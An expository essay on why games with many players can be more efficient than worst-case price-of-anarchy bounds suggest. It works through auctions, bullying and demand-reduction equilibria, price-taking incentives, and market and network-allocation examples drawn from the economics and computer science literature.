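# Why games with many players can be more efficient than worst-case analysis suggests: price-taking and negligible individual influence

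## What does worst-case analysis say about games, and what does it leave out?

The price of anarchy compares the best result a group of people could reach together with the worst result they may settle into when each acts in her own interest. Computer scientists proposed it in 1999 to study networks, and researchers now also use it for auctions, markets and road traffic. A price of anarchy of 1 means that self-interest causes no loss, and a price of anarchy of 2 means that up to half of the possible benefit can be lost. Many of the known values are well above 1. Economists have an older argument that markets with many small buyers should be efficient. Nobody in such a market can move the price, so everybody may as well take it as given, and the goods should then go to the people who value them most. Both views can be right if the wasteful cases depend on somebody having a lot of influence,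 but it isn't easy to tell whether they do.

### Games, equilibria and welfare

A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that gives every player a payoff (or a cost) for each combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. Players may randomise over their strategies, and a game can have many equilibria.

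In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids for one item, and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) uses an example with three bidders who value the item at 10, 20 and 30. Suppose they bid 10, 20 and 20, and the auctioneer breaks the tie in favour of the third bidder. Her profit is 30 − 20 = 10. A lower bid would lose, and a higher bid would cost her more. The others could win only by bidding above 20, which is more than the item is worth to either of them. Nobody can gain by changing only her own bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

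Social welfare in an auction is the total value that the bidders get from what they win, which is 30 in this example. Payments cancel out because the seller receives whatever the winner pays. Here the winner gains 10 and the seller gains 20, which again adds up to 30. A single-item auction therefore loses welfare only when the item goes to someone other than the bidder who values it most.

Bidders usually do not know each other's values. The standard model assumes that each bidder knows her own value and the probability distributions of everybody else's. A strategy is then a rule that turns each possible value into a bid. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, every bidder's rule maximises her expected payoff, whatever her value turns out to be, given the rules that the others follow. (A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which each distribution has only one possible value.)

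Suppose that two bidders in a first-price auction have independent values, each uniform between 0 and 1, and that one of them always bids half her value. If the other has value v and bids b, with b at most 1/2, she wins with probability 2b, so her expected payoff is 2b(v − b). This is highest at b = v/2, so she should bid half her value too. With n such bidders, as Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016) explain in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, each bids a fraction (n − 1)/n of her value. The bidder with the highest value always wins, so no welfare is lost. But this depends on the bidders' values having the same distribution. If there are two bidders and one's value is instead uniform between 0 and 2, the other bids more than she would at any given value, and sometimes wins an item that she valued more.

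The price of anarchy puts a number on such losses:

price of anarchy = (best achievable welfare) ÷ (welfare at the worst equilibrium).

When players have costs instead of payoffs, the fraction is inverted, so it is always at least 1. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of their 1999 paper, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) look at the worst equilibrium because they want to measure what a system loses when its players don't coordinate. Earlier research had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which amounts to assuming some implicit coordination among the players.

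### One game sets the bound for a whole class

Researchers usually want a guarantee for a class of games, such as all first-price auctions with any number of bidders and any distributions of values, rather than the price of anarchy of one game. The price of anarchy of a class is the highest price of anarchy of any game in it, and the game that attains it (or comes arbitrarily close) is the worst-case instance. The other games have no effect on the number, so a class with a million perfectly efficient games and one game whose price of anarchy is 100 has a price of anarchy of 100.

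In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's example, several agents each send some traffic over one of two identical links. The delay on a link equals its traffic, and the system's performance is measured by the expected traffic on the busier link. Suppose there are two agents with one unit of traffic each, and both choose a link by tossing a coin. This is an equilibrium because each agent expects the same delay on either link. Half the time they choose the same link, which then carries 2 units; otherwise each link carries 1. The expected traffic on the busier link is therefore 1.5, compared with an optimum of 1, so the ratio is 3/2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that no game on two identical links has a higher ratio, whatever the number of agents.

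If the same two units of traffic are split among 100 agents who each choose a link by coin toss, the busier link carries about 1.08 units on average, compared with an optimum of 1. The bound of 3/2 still holds for this game, but it is well above the ratio of about 1.08 at this equilibrium.

Worst-case bounds are still useful. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, points out that such a bound covers every equilibrium, so nobody has to predict which one the players will reach. Hartline traces the preference for these bounds to the way computer scientists judge algorithms. Many programs call the same sorting routine on very different inputs, so its designer wants a guarantee that holds for all of them. The same applies to an auction format that many sellers will use for many goods. However, a bound this general doesn't show how common the bad cases are.

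### Selling several identical units

Most results on large auctions concern sales of many identical units, often in one of two formats. In both, each bidder submits a separate bid for her first unit, her second unit and so on, with no bid higher than the one before. If k units are for sale, the k highest bids win one unit each. In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays the same price per unit, here the highest losing bid. In a pay-as-bid (or discriminatory) auction, every winner pays her own winning bids. De Keijzer, Markakis and colleagues (2013), in *On the Inefficiency of Standard Multi-Unit Auctions*, note that the US and UK treasuries have long sold bonds through auctions of these kinds.

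Suppose that three units are for sale to three bidders, each of whom wants at most two, and that everybody bids her true values.

| Bidder | Value of first unit | Value of second unit | Units won | Pays if uniform-price | Pays if pay-as-bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The winning bids are 10, 9 and 6, and the highest losing bid is C's 5. Welfare is 25, the most that these bidders can get from three units.

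However, neither format gives the bidders a reason to bid this way. In the pay-as-bid auction, the winners pay everything the units are worth to them, so they will want to bid less. In the uniform-price auction, A gains by dropping her bid for a second unit. C then wins a unit, the highest losing bid falls to B's 3, and A keeps 10 − 3 = 7 instead of 16 − 10 = 6. Economists call it demand reduction when a bidder bids below her value on later units to lower the price of all the units she wins.

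If all three bidders bid their true value for one unit and zero for a second, each gets one unit for free. This is an equilibrium. To win a second unit, A would have to outbid C's 5, which would raise the price to 5 on both of her units and leave her with a payoff of 6 instead of 10. B and C have even less to gain. Welfare is now 24 instead of 25, a ratio of about 1.04. This small loss comes entirely from bidders who know that their own bids can move the price.

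### The bullying equilibrium

With a single unit, the pay-as-bid auction is the first-price auction, and the uniform-price auction becomes the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Here a bidder's bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she wins, so she can never do better than by bidding her true value. Even so, some equilibria of the second-price auction are very inefficient.

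Suppose one bidder values the item at 100 and the other values it at 1. The second bidder bids 101 and the first bids 0. The second bidder wins, pays 0 and gets a payoff of 1.

Neither bidder can gain by deviating. The low-value bidder already gets the item for free, and she would still pay nothing with any other winning bid. The high-value bidder could win only by bidding at least 101, and she would then pay 101 for an item worth 100 to her, losing 1 instead of breaking even.

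Welfare at this equilibrium is 1, and the best achievable welfare is 100. No outcome is worse, because one of the two bidders always gets the item, so the game's price of anarchy is 100. If the first bidder instead values the item at V and the second bids above V, the same argument gives a price of anarchy of V. Since V can be arbitrarily large, the price of anarchy has no finite bound across second-price auctions. Cole and Tao (2018), in *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency*, call this type of equilibrium "bullying".

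One objection to measuring the loss as a ratio is that the ratio depends on where zero is set. If each bidder also owned something worth 500 that was unaffected by the auction, nobody would bid differently, but the ratio would fall from 100 to 1,100/1,001, or about 1.1. Hartline calls this a standard criticism in economics. He answers that zero has a natural meaning in an auction, which is that nobody gets anything, and that a ratio stays the same when all the values double. This seems reasonable for auctions, although a ratio of 100 can describe a loss of a few pennies.

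A more serious objection is that the bully behaves strangely. Her bid of 101 gains her nothing over a bid of 1 as long as her rival bids 0, and she would lose 99 if the rival bid 100. Feldman, Fu and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*, call such equilibria "arguably unnatural" and follow the common practice of assuming that bidders do not overbid. This assumption rules out the bully's equilibrium, because if the low-value bidder never bids above 1, the high-value bidder can win for at most 1, and she will. But the assumption restricts how people behave, and it does not rule out demand reduction, in which nobody bids above her value. De Keijzer and colleagues give a two-bidder uniform-price auction without overbidding in which the ratio approaches 2 as the number of units grows.

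### Why more players need not help

Such instances may disappear when there are many players and each has little effect. The bully succeeds because her one bid raises the price her rival faces from 0 to 101. In the three-unit auction, A holds back because her second bid would raise the price of her first unit. In a market with thousands of buyers and units, a single bid should hardly change the price, so a buyer could act as a price-taker, choosing as if her own action left prices unchanged.

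But the number of players cannot do this work by itself. Take any game with k players and add one more who has a single strategy, gets nothing and affects nobody. The new game has k + 1 players, the same equilibria for the original players and the same welfare. In this sense every k-player game is a special case of a (k + 1)-player game. If P(k) is the highest price of anarchy among the k-player games of some class, and the class allows such dummy players, then

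P(k) ≤ P(k + 1).

A worst-case bound can therefore stay the same or get worse as players join, but it cannot improve. Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues (2015) make this point in *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games*, although they consider worst-case bounds overly pessimistic and the product of "pathological examples". In the bullying auction, adding 998 bidders who value the item at 0 and bid 0 brings the total to a thousand but leaves the price of anarchy at 100.

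One might reply that dummies are not real competitors. Blume, Heidhues and colleagues (2006), in *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction*, show that real competitors are not enough either. They study auctions that reduce to the second-price auction when there is one unit, with three or more bidders whose values are private and random. Some equilibria remain in which there are exactly as many bids at or above the highest possible value as there are units, and every other bid is zero. With one unit and values uniform between 0 and 1, this means that one bidder always bids 1 and everybody else bids 0. The winner's value averages 1/2, whereas the highest of n values averages n/(n + 1), so the ratio at this equilibrium is 2n/(n + 1). It rises from 1.5 with three bidders to 1.98 with a hundred. The extra bidders raise the best achievable welfare and the bully wastes it. (A positive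 reserve price, below which the seller refuses to sell, removes these equilibria.)

In that auction, only the number of bidders has grown. There is still one item, and one bid still determines what everybody else would have to pay for it. Cole and Tao observe that the bullying equilibrium survives even if the number of units grows too, with many copies of every bidder and of the item.

Another approach is to assume from the start that individuals have no influence. An atomic game has finitely many players of positive size, like the bidders in all of these examples. A nonatomic game is an idealisation with a continuum of players of size zero, such as traffic that flows like a liquid, in which no single player affects anybody else. Treating a nonatomic game as an approximation of an atomic game with very many players requires a proof. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion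 Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a broad class of traffic-like games, provided that each player's share of the traffic shrinks to zero. The paper also warns that some results of this type are fragile, and that auctions can remain inefficient however many bidders and objects there are.

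## Why should players who cannot move prices produce an efficient outcome?

The economists' argument has three steps. A trader who holds back to influence the price gains at most the price change she causes multiplied by the quantity she still trades. If that price change tends to zero, so does her gain, and she does nearly as well by acting as a price-taker. If everybody acts as a price-taker and supply equals demand, the result is a Walrasian equilibrium, which is efficient. Each step has a short proof, but combining them is harder because how far one trader can move the price depends on what all the others do.

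### The three steps

Suppose a buyer gets a value of v(x) from x units and pays p for each, so that her payoff is v(x) − px. Let x be the quantity she would choose as a price-taker. If she buys y units instead, and this lowers the price by d, her payoff becomes

v(y) − (p − d)y = [v(y) − py] + dy.

The part in brackets is her payoff from y units at the old price. It cannot exceed v(x) − px, because x was her best choice at that price, so she gains at most dy. The same reasoning applies to a seller who raises the price by withholding goods.

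In the three-unit auction described earlier, bidder A saved 2 on the unit she kept by giving up a second unit that would have brought her a profit of 1. If her bid had moved the price by less than 1, she would have had no reason to give up the second unit.

So a trader with almost no effect on the price has almost nothing to gain from using it. The remaining step is to show that price-taking leads to efficiency. In a Walrasian equilibrium, everybody gets a favourite affordable bundle at the going prices, and markets clear. Suppose person i gets the bundle xᵢ, and compare this with any other way of dividing the same goods, in which she gets yᵢ. Since xᵢ is her best choice at these prices,

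vᵢ(xᵢ) − p·xᵢ ≥ vᵢ(yᵢ) − p·yᵢ.

When we add this up over everyone, the price terms cancel because both divisions use the same total quantity of goods. The total value of the x bundles is therefore at least as high as that of the y bundles, so no other division gives higher welfare. If markets clear but each of n people falls short of her best choice by at most ε, then by the same argument welfare is at most nε below the maximum, or ε per person.

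This version assumes that people can measure their gains in money. Without that assumption, a Walrasian equilibrium is still Pareto efficient, meaning that no other allocation makes somebody better off without making anybody worse off. *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* (Hammond, 2004) mentions an exception for economies with an infinite future and infinitely many people.

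The proof assumes that people act as price-takers, whatever their size or reasons. The economist Oskar Lange based a 1938 proposal for market socialism on this, which Makowski and Ostroy (1992) discuss at length in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*. A planning board would announce prices and adjust them until supply met demand. The managers of state enterprises would be large enough to influence these prices, so the board would impose price-taking on them as an accounting rule. But a manager who could do better by breaking the rule might break it. The early efficiency theorems did not address this problem either, because they assumed that people honestly report what they want at each price, as Paes Leme, Nisan and colleagues point out in *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism*. Small size matters because it gives people a reason to take prices as given when nobody enforces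 the rule.

### What a price change does to welfare

Even a tiny trader has some effect on the price, and a one-penny rise in the price of a million units transfers 10,000 pounds from buyers to sellers. In general, if the price rises by d while q units change hands, buyers lose dq and sellers gain dq, so total welfare stays the same.

Welfare falls only if some worthwhile trades no longer happen. Close to the efficient quantity, these trades are worth very little, because the last buyer values her unit at about what it costs the last seller to provide it. The loss is therefore roughly a small price gap multiplied by a small quantity. (Road congestion is different, since nobody receives the time that a driver costs the others.)

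Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model shows how fast this loss can shrink. Suppose n firms make the same product at no cost, and each decides how much to produce. If they produce Q in total, the price is 1 − Q. If a firm's rivals produce R in total, the firm earns q(1 − R − q) by producing q, which is highest at q = (1 − R)/2. When every firm does this, each produces 1/(n + 1), so total output is n/(n + 1) and the price is 1/(n + 1).

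Since production costs nothing, the efficient output is 1, where the price is zero and welfare is 1/2 (the area under the demand curve). The firms produce 1/(n + 1) less than this. The value of the missing output to buyers falls linearly from 1/(n + 1) per unit to zero, so the lost welfare is the area of a triangle, which is half of 1/(n + 1)². As a share of the best achievable welfare, the loss is 1/(n + 1)².

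| Firms | Total output | Price | Share of welfare lost | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 25% | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 11.1% | 1.125 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.83% | 1.008 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.01% | 1.0001 |

With ten firms, the price is still 0.091 above the efficient level, and buyers pay the firms about 0.083 in total. Welfare falls by only about 0.004, a twentieth of that payment.

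The incentive to depart from price-taking also shrinks as the number of firms grows. If each of n firms produced 1/n, the price would be zero and no firm would earn anything. A single firm could then gain by halving its output, but it would earn only 1/(4n²), which is 0.0025 with ten firms.

### Receiving what one adds

Joseph Ostroy and Louis Makowski explain the efficiency of competition differently, starting from a trader's marginal contribution. This is the highest welfare everybody can reach together minus the highest welfare the others could reach without her. In their account, each trader receives exactly this amount under perfect competition. Ostroy (1980) called this property the no-surplus condition in *The no-surplus condition as a characterization of perfectly competitive equilibrium*.

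A trader has no power over her partners if they can replace her at no loss. Such a trader must receive at least as much as she adds, because otherwise her partners would be keeping the difference and would be worse off without her.

Makowski and Ostroy illustrate this with a worker; the numbers here are invented. Suppose a firm produces 20L − L² from L days of work, so that each extra day adds less than the one before. With five days of work, it produces 75. The last bit of work adds output at a rate of 10 per day, so a price-taking firm pays a daily wage of 10. If one worker supplies all five days, she earns 50, which is two thirds of her contribution, since the firm would produce nothing without her. If 100 workers supply a twentieth of a day each, each earns 0.5. Output would fall by 0.5025 if one of them stayed at home, so each receives 99.5% of her contribution.

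The single worker in this example takes the wage as given, and the outcome is efficient. But she could raise her wage by working less, so taking it as given isn't in her interest. Makowski and Ostroy make the same point about a firm that is the only possible producer of some product. If its costs are proportional to its output and it takes prices as given, it earns no profit, however much people value the product. Their example is Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera.

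Suppose instead that a trader always receives her full marginal contribution, whatever she does. Her payoff is then

(welfare of everybody) − (welfare the others could reach without her).

Suppose a player's payoff equals her marginal contribution, which is total welfare with her minus total welfare without her. She cannot influence the second term, so she maximises her own payoff by maximising everyone's welfare. For example, an entrepreneur who can introduce only one of two products will choose the one that is worth more to society. In *Optimal Entry and the Marginal Contribution of a Player*, Kawamata (2000) finds that a firm's profit equals its marginal contribution in a market with a continuum of potential firms, so entry is optimal when the last firms to enter make zero profit.

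The second-price auction follows the same principle. If one bidder values the item at 100, the other values it at 1, and both bid truthfully, the winner's payoff is 99, which is what her presence adds. This auction is the simplest of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, in which each participant's payoff is her marginal contribution, plus or minus a fixed sum. Any mechanism that is efficient and makes truthful reporting optimal must belong to this family, but when participants have market power, it typically needs outside money to make the payments. Makowski and Ostroy (1987) found that such a mechanism balances its budget and has everyone participate willingly only under perfect competition.

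On this account, small size may not be enough, because a tiny trader who sells something unusual can still be hard to replace. In *Nonatomic Economies and the Boundaries of Perfect Competition*, Ostroy and Zame (1994) construct an economy with a continuum of traders and a continuum of differentiated goods. It has Walrasian equilibria but imperfect competition. They therefore distinguish between having infinitesimal traders and having thick markets, in which many people trade the same thing.

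### How much can one trader gain by misreporting?

Hammond notes that each person in a finite economy nearly always has some influence over prices. In 1964, Robert Aumann removed this influence by assuming a continuum of traders. He proved that the Walrasian allocations in this model are exactly the allocations in the core, the set of allocations where no group of traders can do better by trading only among themselves. This result does not show whether a trader in a large but finite market has a reason to act as a price-taker.

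Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, studied economies in which people start with some goods and trade them. Each person announces what she would buy or sell at every possible price, and the market uses prices that balance these announcements. A person can generally do better by misstating her demand, but Postlewaite and Roberts proved that the most anyone can gain this way goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, provided that one of two conditions holds. Either the economy grows by replication, which adds copies of the same people, or the growing economies approach a limit economy at which equilibrium prices behave continuously. An economy can have several equilibrium prices, and continuity means that a small change in the economy changes the set of these prices only slightly.

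An auction shows what can go wrong without these conditions. Suppose 1,000 identical units are for sale in a uniform-price auction, and 999 bidders want one unit each, which they value at 10. One more bidder values a first unit at 10 and a second at 9. If everybody bids truthfully, her bid of 9 is the highest losing bid and sets the price, so she gets one unit for 9 and her payoff is 1. If she bids zero for the second unit, the price falls to zero and her payoff is 10. With a million units and 999,999 single-unit bidders, bidding zero for the second unit would still gain her 9.

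This works because truthful demand exceeds supply by exactly one unit, and her second bid accounts for that unit. Without that bid, supply equals demand at every price from 0 to 10, so a single bid can move the price a long way. Replication removes this influence because, with two copies of every participant and every unit for sale, her twin's bid of 9 keeps the price at 9 whatever she does. The allocation in this example is efficient at either price, so her influence greatly reduces the seller's revenue without reducing total welfare.

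Postlewaite and Roberts gave an example of failure, which Thomson (1979) adapts in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games*. His version has 2k sellers, 2k − 1 ordinary buyers and one special buyer. As k grows, the ordinary buyers' demand and the sellers' supply come to be equal at two different prices, and the special buyer's report determines which price clears the market. The same false report works for every k and always moves the price by the same amount. The preferences in the example are unremarkable, except that they "match up" in a special way. Thomson thinks most growing economies will satisfy the continuity condition, but he does not prove it.

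Johansen (1977), in *Price-Taking Behavior*, compared Aumann's theorem with other justifications of price-taking and argued that they complement each other, because showing that price-taking is viable requires examining every feasible way of departing from it. Aumann's theorem is about groups that trade separately, for example, whereas Postlewaite and Roberts consider an individual who misstates her demand. The argument is fair, but it leaves out the difficulty that everybody may misstate their demand at the same time.

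### Why honest reporting can be nearly optimal and equilibria inefficient

The bullying equilibrium exists in a second-price auction even though truthful bidding is always optimal. The bully has a great deal of influence, which could explain the inefficiency, but Thomson proved that inefficient equilibria can also survive in markets with any number of buyers and sellers, even when those markets are replicated.

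A simple case of his construction has k buyers and k sellers of a divisible good. A buyer who already has x units values a little more at 1 − x per unit, and a seller who has already sold x units can provide a little more at a cost of x per unit. If everybody reports truthfully, the price is 1/2 and each buyer gets 1/2 unit. Welfare is then 1/4 per buyer-seller pair, which is the maximum.

Truthful reporting is nearly optimal in this market. If everyone else is truthful, a buyer in a market with k pairs can raise her payoff by misreporting, but only by a fraction 1/(4k² − 1). This is a third with one pair, 0.25% with ten pairs and about one part in four million with a thousand.

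Now suppose that everybody reports wanting to trade close to 1/4 unit, almost regardless of the price:

- each buyer reports a demand of 1/4 − (p − 1/2)/(2k − 1);
- each seller reports a supply of 1/4 + (p − 1/2)/(2k − 1).

The price is again 1/2, but each buyer gets only 1/4 unit. To see why nobody wants to change her report, consider what is left for one buyer at each price. The k sellers supply their reported amounts, and the other k − 1 buyers take theirs. Subtracting one from the other leaves

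1/4 + (p − 1/2) = p − 1/4.

The number of traders has dropped out of the calculation. To get x units, the buyer must push the price up to x + 1/4, just as if she were dealing with a single seller. Her payoff is then x − x²/2 − x(x + 1/4), which is highest at x = 1/4, the amount her report gives her. The same calculation works for the sellers, so these reports form an equilibrium for every k.

Welfare per pair is 3/16 instead of 1/4, a ratio of 4/3, and this ratio is the same with a thousand pairs or a million. With steeper or flatter reports, the construction supports any trade between zero and 1/2 at the same price. If each pair trades only 0.01 units, the ratio is about 25, and it grows without bound as trade approaches zero.

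At the 4/3 equilibrium, a buyer who switched to truthful reporting would drive the price up to 5/8 and so lose a quarter of her payoff, even though truthful reporting is almost optimal when the others are honest. Thomson explains the difference by how small distortions add up. Each person's distorted report makes the market slightly less responsive to price, and many such reports together give everybody a large effect on the price again.

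This does not contradict Postlewaite and Roberts, because their continuity condition fails here. As k grows, the reported demand and supply both approach a fixed 1/4 unit, so in the limit a whole range of prices clears the market. The true economy is well behaved, but the price depends on the reported one. Thomson argues that such reports cannot legitimately be assumed away when they form an equilibrium. Safra (1983), in *Existence of Equilibrium for Walrasian Endowment Games*, makes a similar point about people who misreport the goods they own, writing that results on shrinking incentives "give us no indication" of what the set of equilibria looks like.

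The bad equilibrium looks fragile. Suppose there are a thousand pairs, and ten buyers and ten sellers always report truthfully while everybody else keeps to the reports above. Each remaining trader's effect on the price would fall to about a twentieth of what it was, and she would no longer want to hold back so much. For the equilibrium to hold, each trader has to be confident that nearly everybody else is distorting their report in just the right way.

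Jackson and Manelli (1997), in *Approximately competitive equilibria in large finite economies*, allow a consumer to report any demand that does at least as well as her true demand in some situation she finds plausible. They identify conditions under which every market-clearing outcome of the reported economy comes close to a competitive equilibrium of the true economy as the number of people grows. The conditions in an earlier version, *Approximate Competitive Equilibria in Large Economies* (Jackson and Manelli, 1994), include restrictions on what people believe others will do. Some such restriction seems necessary, since a trader who expects everybody else to report an almost fixed quantity is right to report one too.

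Another option is to use a game in which people cannot submit whole demand curves. In Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler's 1978 market game, each good has its own trading post, where some people offer units for sale and others bid money (strictly, a unit of account) for them. The price is the total of the bids divided by the number of units, and each bidder receives units in proportion to her bid. In *Price Taking as the Asymptotic Limit of Strategic Behavior*, Koutsougeras calculates how far a trader's incentives differ from those of a price-taker. If the others offer Q units and she buys z, a little more costs her Q/(Q − z) times the going price per unit. When she buys one unit, this cost is 11% above the price if the others offer 10 units and 0.1% above it if they offer 1,000.

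No trader in this game can make the others' offers less responsive to price, so the distortions do not build up as they do in Thomson's example. Koutsougeras proves that behaviour approaches price-taking at every equilibrium in which the average amount on offer stays above some positive level, and that the remaining gap is roughly inversely proportional to the number of traders. But he has to assume that markets stay active, because nobody gains by going to a trading post alone, and so a closed market is an equilibrium however many people would like to trade.

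The details of the game also matter when firms set prices instead of quantities. *Approximate Bertrand Equilibria in a Replicated Industry* (Dixon, 1987) shows that, in a large enough industry, the outcome is approximately competitive whenever no firm can gain more than a sufficiently small amount by deviating. The outcome is then nearly efficient as long as everybody behaves nearly optimally, although this result depends on how customers respond when a firm cannot serve all of them. In Thomson's market, by contrast, half the efficient trade never takes place even though every trader behaves optimally.

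Truthful demand is nearly optimal for a trader when the others report at or near the truth, but this does not imply that every equilibrium is nearly efficient. In an equilibrium, each report only has to be a best response to the others, and all of them may be far from the truth. A proof that covers every equilibrium therefore has to bound the efficiency loss without assuming that anyone reports truthfully. The smoothness method is designed to do this.

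## What exactly has to be large?

The bullying equilibrium remains an equilibrium in a uniform-price auction with n copies of the item and n copies of each bidder. The n bidders who value a unit at 1 each bid 101, the n bidders who value a unit at 100 each bid 0, and the low-value bidders win every unit for free. A high-value bidder who bid more than 101 would displace one of them, but she would pay the displaced bid of 101, which is more than the unit is worth to her. The price of anarchy is 100 for every n.

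With a million copies, each bidder wants a millionth of the supply but can still move the price from 0 to 101. Cole and Tao trace this to the exact match between the number of units and the number of low-value bidders. With one more unit for sale, a high-value bidder could buy it for almost nothing. With one unit fewer, one of the bids of 101 would lose and set the price, and every winner would pay 101 for a unit worth 1. The equilibrium holds only because every bidder is certain that the numbers match.

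### Demand reduction in a market of any size

A similar match can sustain demand reduction without anyone bidding above her value. Feldman and colleagues use an example from *Efficiency of Large Private Value Auctions* (Swinkels 2001). In it, k units are for sale to k bidders who want two each. Each bidder draws two random numbers between 2 and 3, and she values a first unit at the higher number and a second at the lower.

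Suppose everybody bids her true value for the first unit and zero for the second, as in the three-unit auction. Each bidder then wins one unit for free. If a bidder won a second unit, the price would rise to at least 2 per unit, and she would pay it on both units. She would pay at least 4 more for a unit worth at most 3, so nobody wants to deviate.

Welfare per unit is the average of the higher of two draws, about 2.67. The efficient allocation gives the units to the k highest of all 2k values. When k is large, these are roughly the values above 2.5, which average 2.75. The ratio of efficient welfare to equilibrium welfare is 1.0125 with two bidders, about 1.027 with ten and about 1.031 with a hundred, so the loss grows slightly as the market gets larger. The loss can be bigger with other values. If half the bidders value each of two units at 1.99 and the other half value each at 1, the same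 way of bidding is still an equilibrium, and the ratio is about 1.33 however many bidders there are.

Bidders shade only their second bids because a first bid sets the price only when it loses, and then the bidder buys nothing. A losing second bid can set the price of the first unit. Suppose a bidder values her second unit at v and is thinking of raising her bid for it slightly above b. There are two effects:

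- If exactly k − 1 rival bids are above b, she wins one unit and her own second bid sets the price. Raising it costs her the full amount of the increase.
- If the increase takes her past the (k − 1)th highest rival bid, she wins a second unit and gains v − b.

At her best bid, the two effects balance, so that

(v − b) × h(b) = probability that exactly k − 1 rival bids exceed b,

where h(b) is the probability density of the (k − 1)th highest rival bid at b. Her reason to shade therefore depends on the chance of one exact count. In Swinkels' example, each of her k − 1 rivals bids at least 2 for a first unit and zero for a second. For any b between 0 and 2, the probability on the right is 1, so a positive second bid in this range wins nothing and raises the price of her first unit.

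Zero bids don't require such special numbers. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn (1998) give conditions under which every bidder is certain to bid zero for her second unit, even though she values it and bidding is free. In extreme cases, this makes the price zero.

### Uncertainty about the exact count

Suppose now that each bidder in Swinkels' example has a 10% chance of not turning up, independently of the others. With 1,000 bidders and 1,000 units, there are about 100 more units than first-unit bids. A bidder who offered a penny for a second unit would almost certainly win one, so bidding zero for it no longer makes sense. Other bidders reason the same way, and competition for the spare units raises the second bids and the price.

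The bullying equilibrium fails for the same reason. If 10% of the low-value bidders stay away, high-value bidders will compete for the spare units and bid up to 100. The remaining bullies would then pay about 100 for a unit worth 1 to them, so they would stop.

A second bid can still affect the price after this change, but only if the number of rival bids above it is exactly right. When 1,000 bidders each turn up with probability 90%, the most likely number of arrivals has a probability of about 4%. With 100,000 bidders, this falls to about 0.4%. Feldman and colleagues prove a general bound for bidders who submit one bid each and stay away with probability δ. For any level of bids and any number q, the probability that exactly q bids above that level arrive is at most

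2 ÷ √(q × δ × (1 − δ)).

If each bidder can submit up to r bids, the bound is r times as large, so it is useful only if individual demand stays small relative to the market. The bound holds for any bids, whereas traders in Thomson's market could give each other influence by submitting reports that hardly responded to the price. Random arrival limits how much influence bidders can give each other this way, because they can't choose who turns up.

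Uncertainty about supply works in much the same way when there is only one good. If the bids are ranked from highest to lowest and s units are for sale, the price is the bid in position s + 1. When a bidder with a single bid drops out, the price falls at most to the next bid on the list, so her influence is at most the gap between two neighbouring bids. The gaps add up to at most the highest bid, B. If no single supply level has a probability above 1/L, her expected influence is therefore at most B/L.

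In the bullying auction, the list has a single gap, from 101 to 0. A bidder can move the price by 101 if everybody knows that supply is n, but by only about 1 on average if supply is equally likely to be any of 100 numbers. Swinkels used uncertainty about demand and supply to prove that large auctions of identical units come arbitrarily close to efficiency.

Cole and Tao think it unlikely that anyone in a large market would know the numbers precisely. This seems right for online advertising, where the number of page views and the set of competing advertisers change constantly. It is less clearly right when the seller announces the quantity in advance and the same bidders turn up every time.

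### One big player among many small ones

Uncertainty about small players does not help if one player is large. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, study users who share a communication link. Each user offers a payment and gets a share of the capacity equal to her share of all the payments. This is the rule of Postlewaite and Schmeidler's trading posts, so if capacity is 1, a user with a share d pays 1/(1 − d) times the going price for a little more. If she values capacity at a per unit and the price is T, she therefore buys until

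a(1 − d) = T.

A price-taker would instead buy more whenever a is above T. The factor 1 − d comes from the user's influence on the price. It is close to 1 when her share is small, so a user with 1% of the capacity behaves almost like a price-taker. A user with half of the capacity buys as if it were worth only half as much to her.

Suppose that one user values capacity at 1 per unit and very many tiny users value it at 1/2. The tiny users have shares near zero, so the condition gives T = 1/2. The big user's condition is then 1 − d = 1/2, so she gets half the capacity. Welfare is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The best outcome would give her all the capacity, for a welfare of 1, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

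Buying more would raise the price too much for the big user. The tiny users pay 1/4 in total, so to get 90% of the capacity, she would have to pay nine times that, or 2.25, for something worth 0.9 to her.

If the tiny users value capacity at s instead of 1/2, the big user's share is 1 − s and welfare is 1 − s + s², which is lowest at s = 1/2. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that no other set of users does worse, as long as more capacity is always worth more and each extra bit adds no more value than the one before.

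Having more small users makes this loss larger:

| Small users | Big user's share of capacity | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 1.200 |
| 10 | 52.4% | 1.313 |
| 100 | 50.2% | 1.331 |
| Unlimited | 50.0% | 1.333 |

Adding more big users, by contrast, reduces the loss. Suppose m users value capacity at 1 and compete with an unlimited number of tiny users. With the worst value of s, each big user gets a share of 1/(2m), and the fraction of welfare lost is 1/(4m). The loss is 25% with one big user, 12.5% with two and 2.5% with ten.

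A simple general bound also holds when each user's value per unit is constant. No user buys capacity that they value at less than the price. If the highest value is 1 and the user who has it gets a share d, the price is 1 − d. All the capacity therefore goes to users who value it at 1 − d or more, and the loss is at most d. So in this game, the share of the user who values capacity most has to become small.

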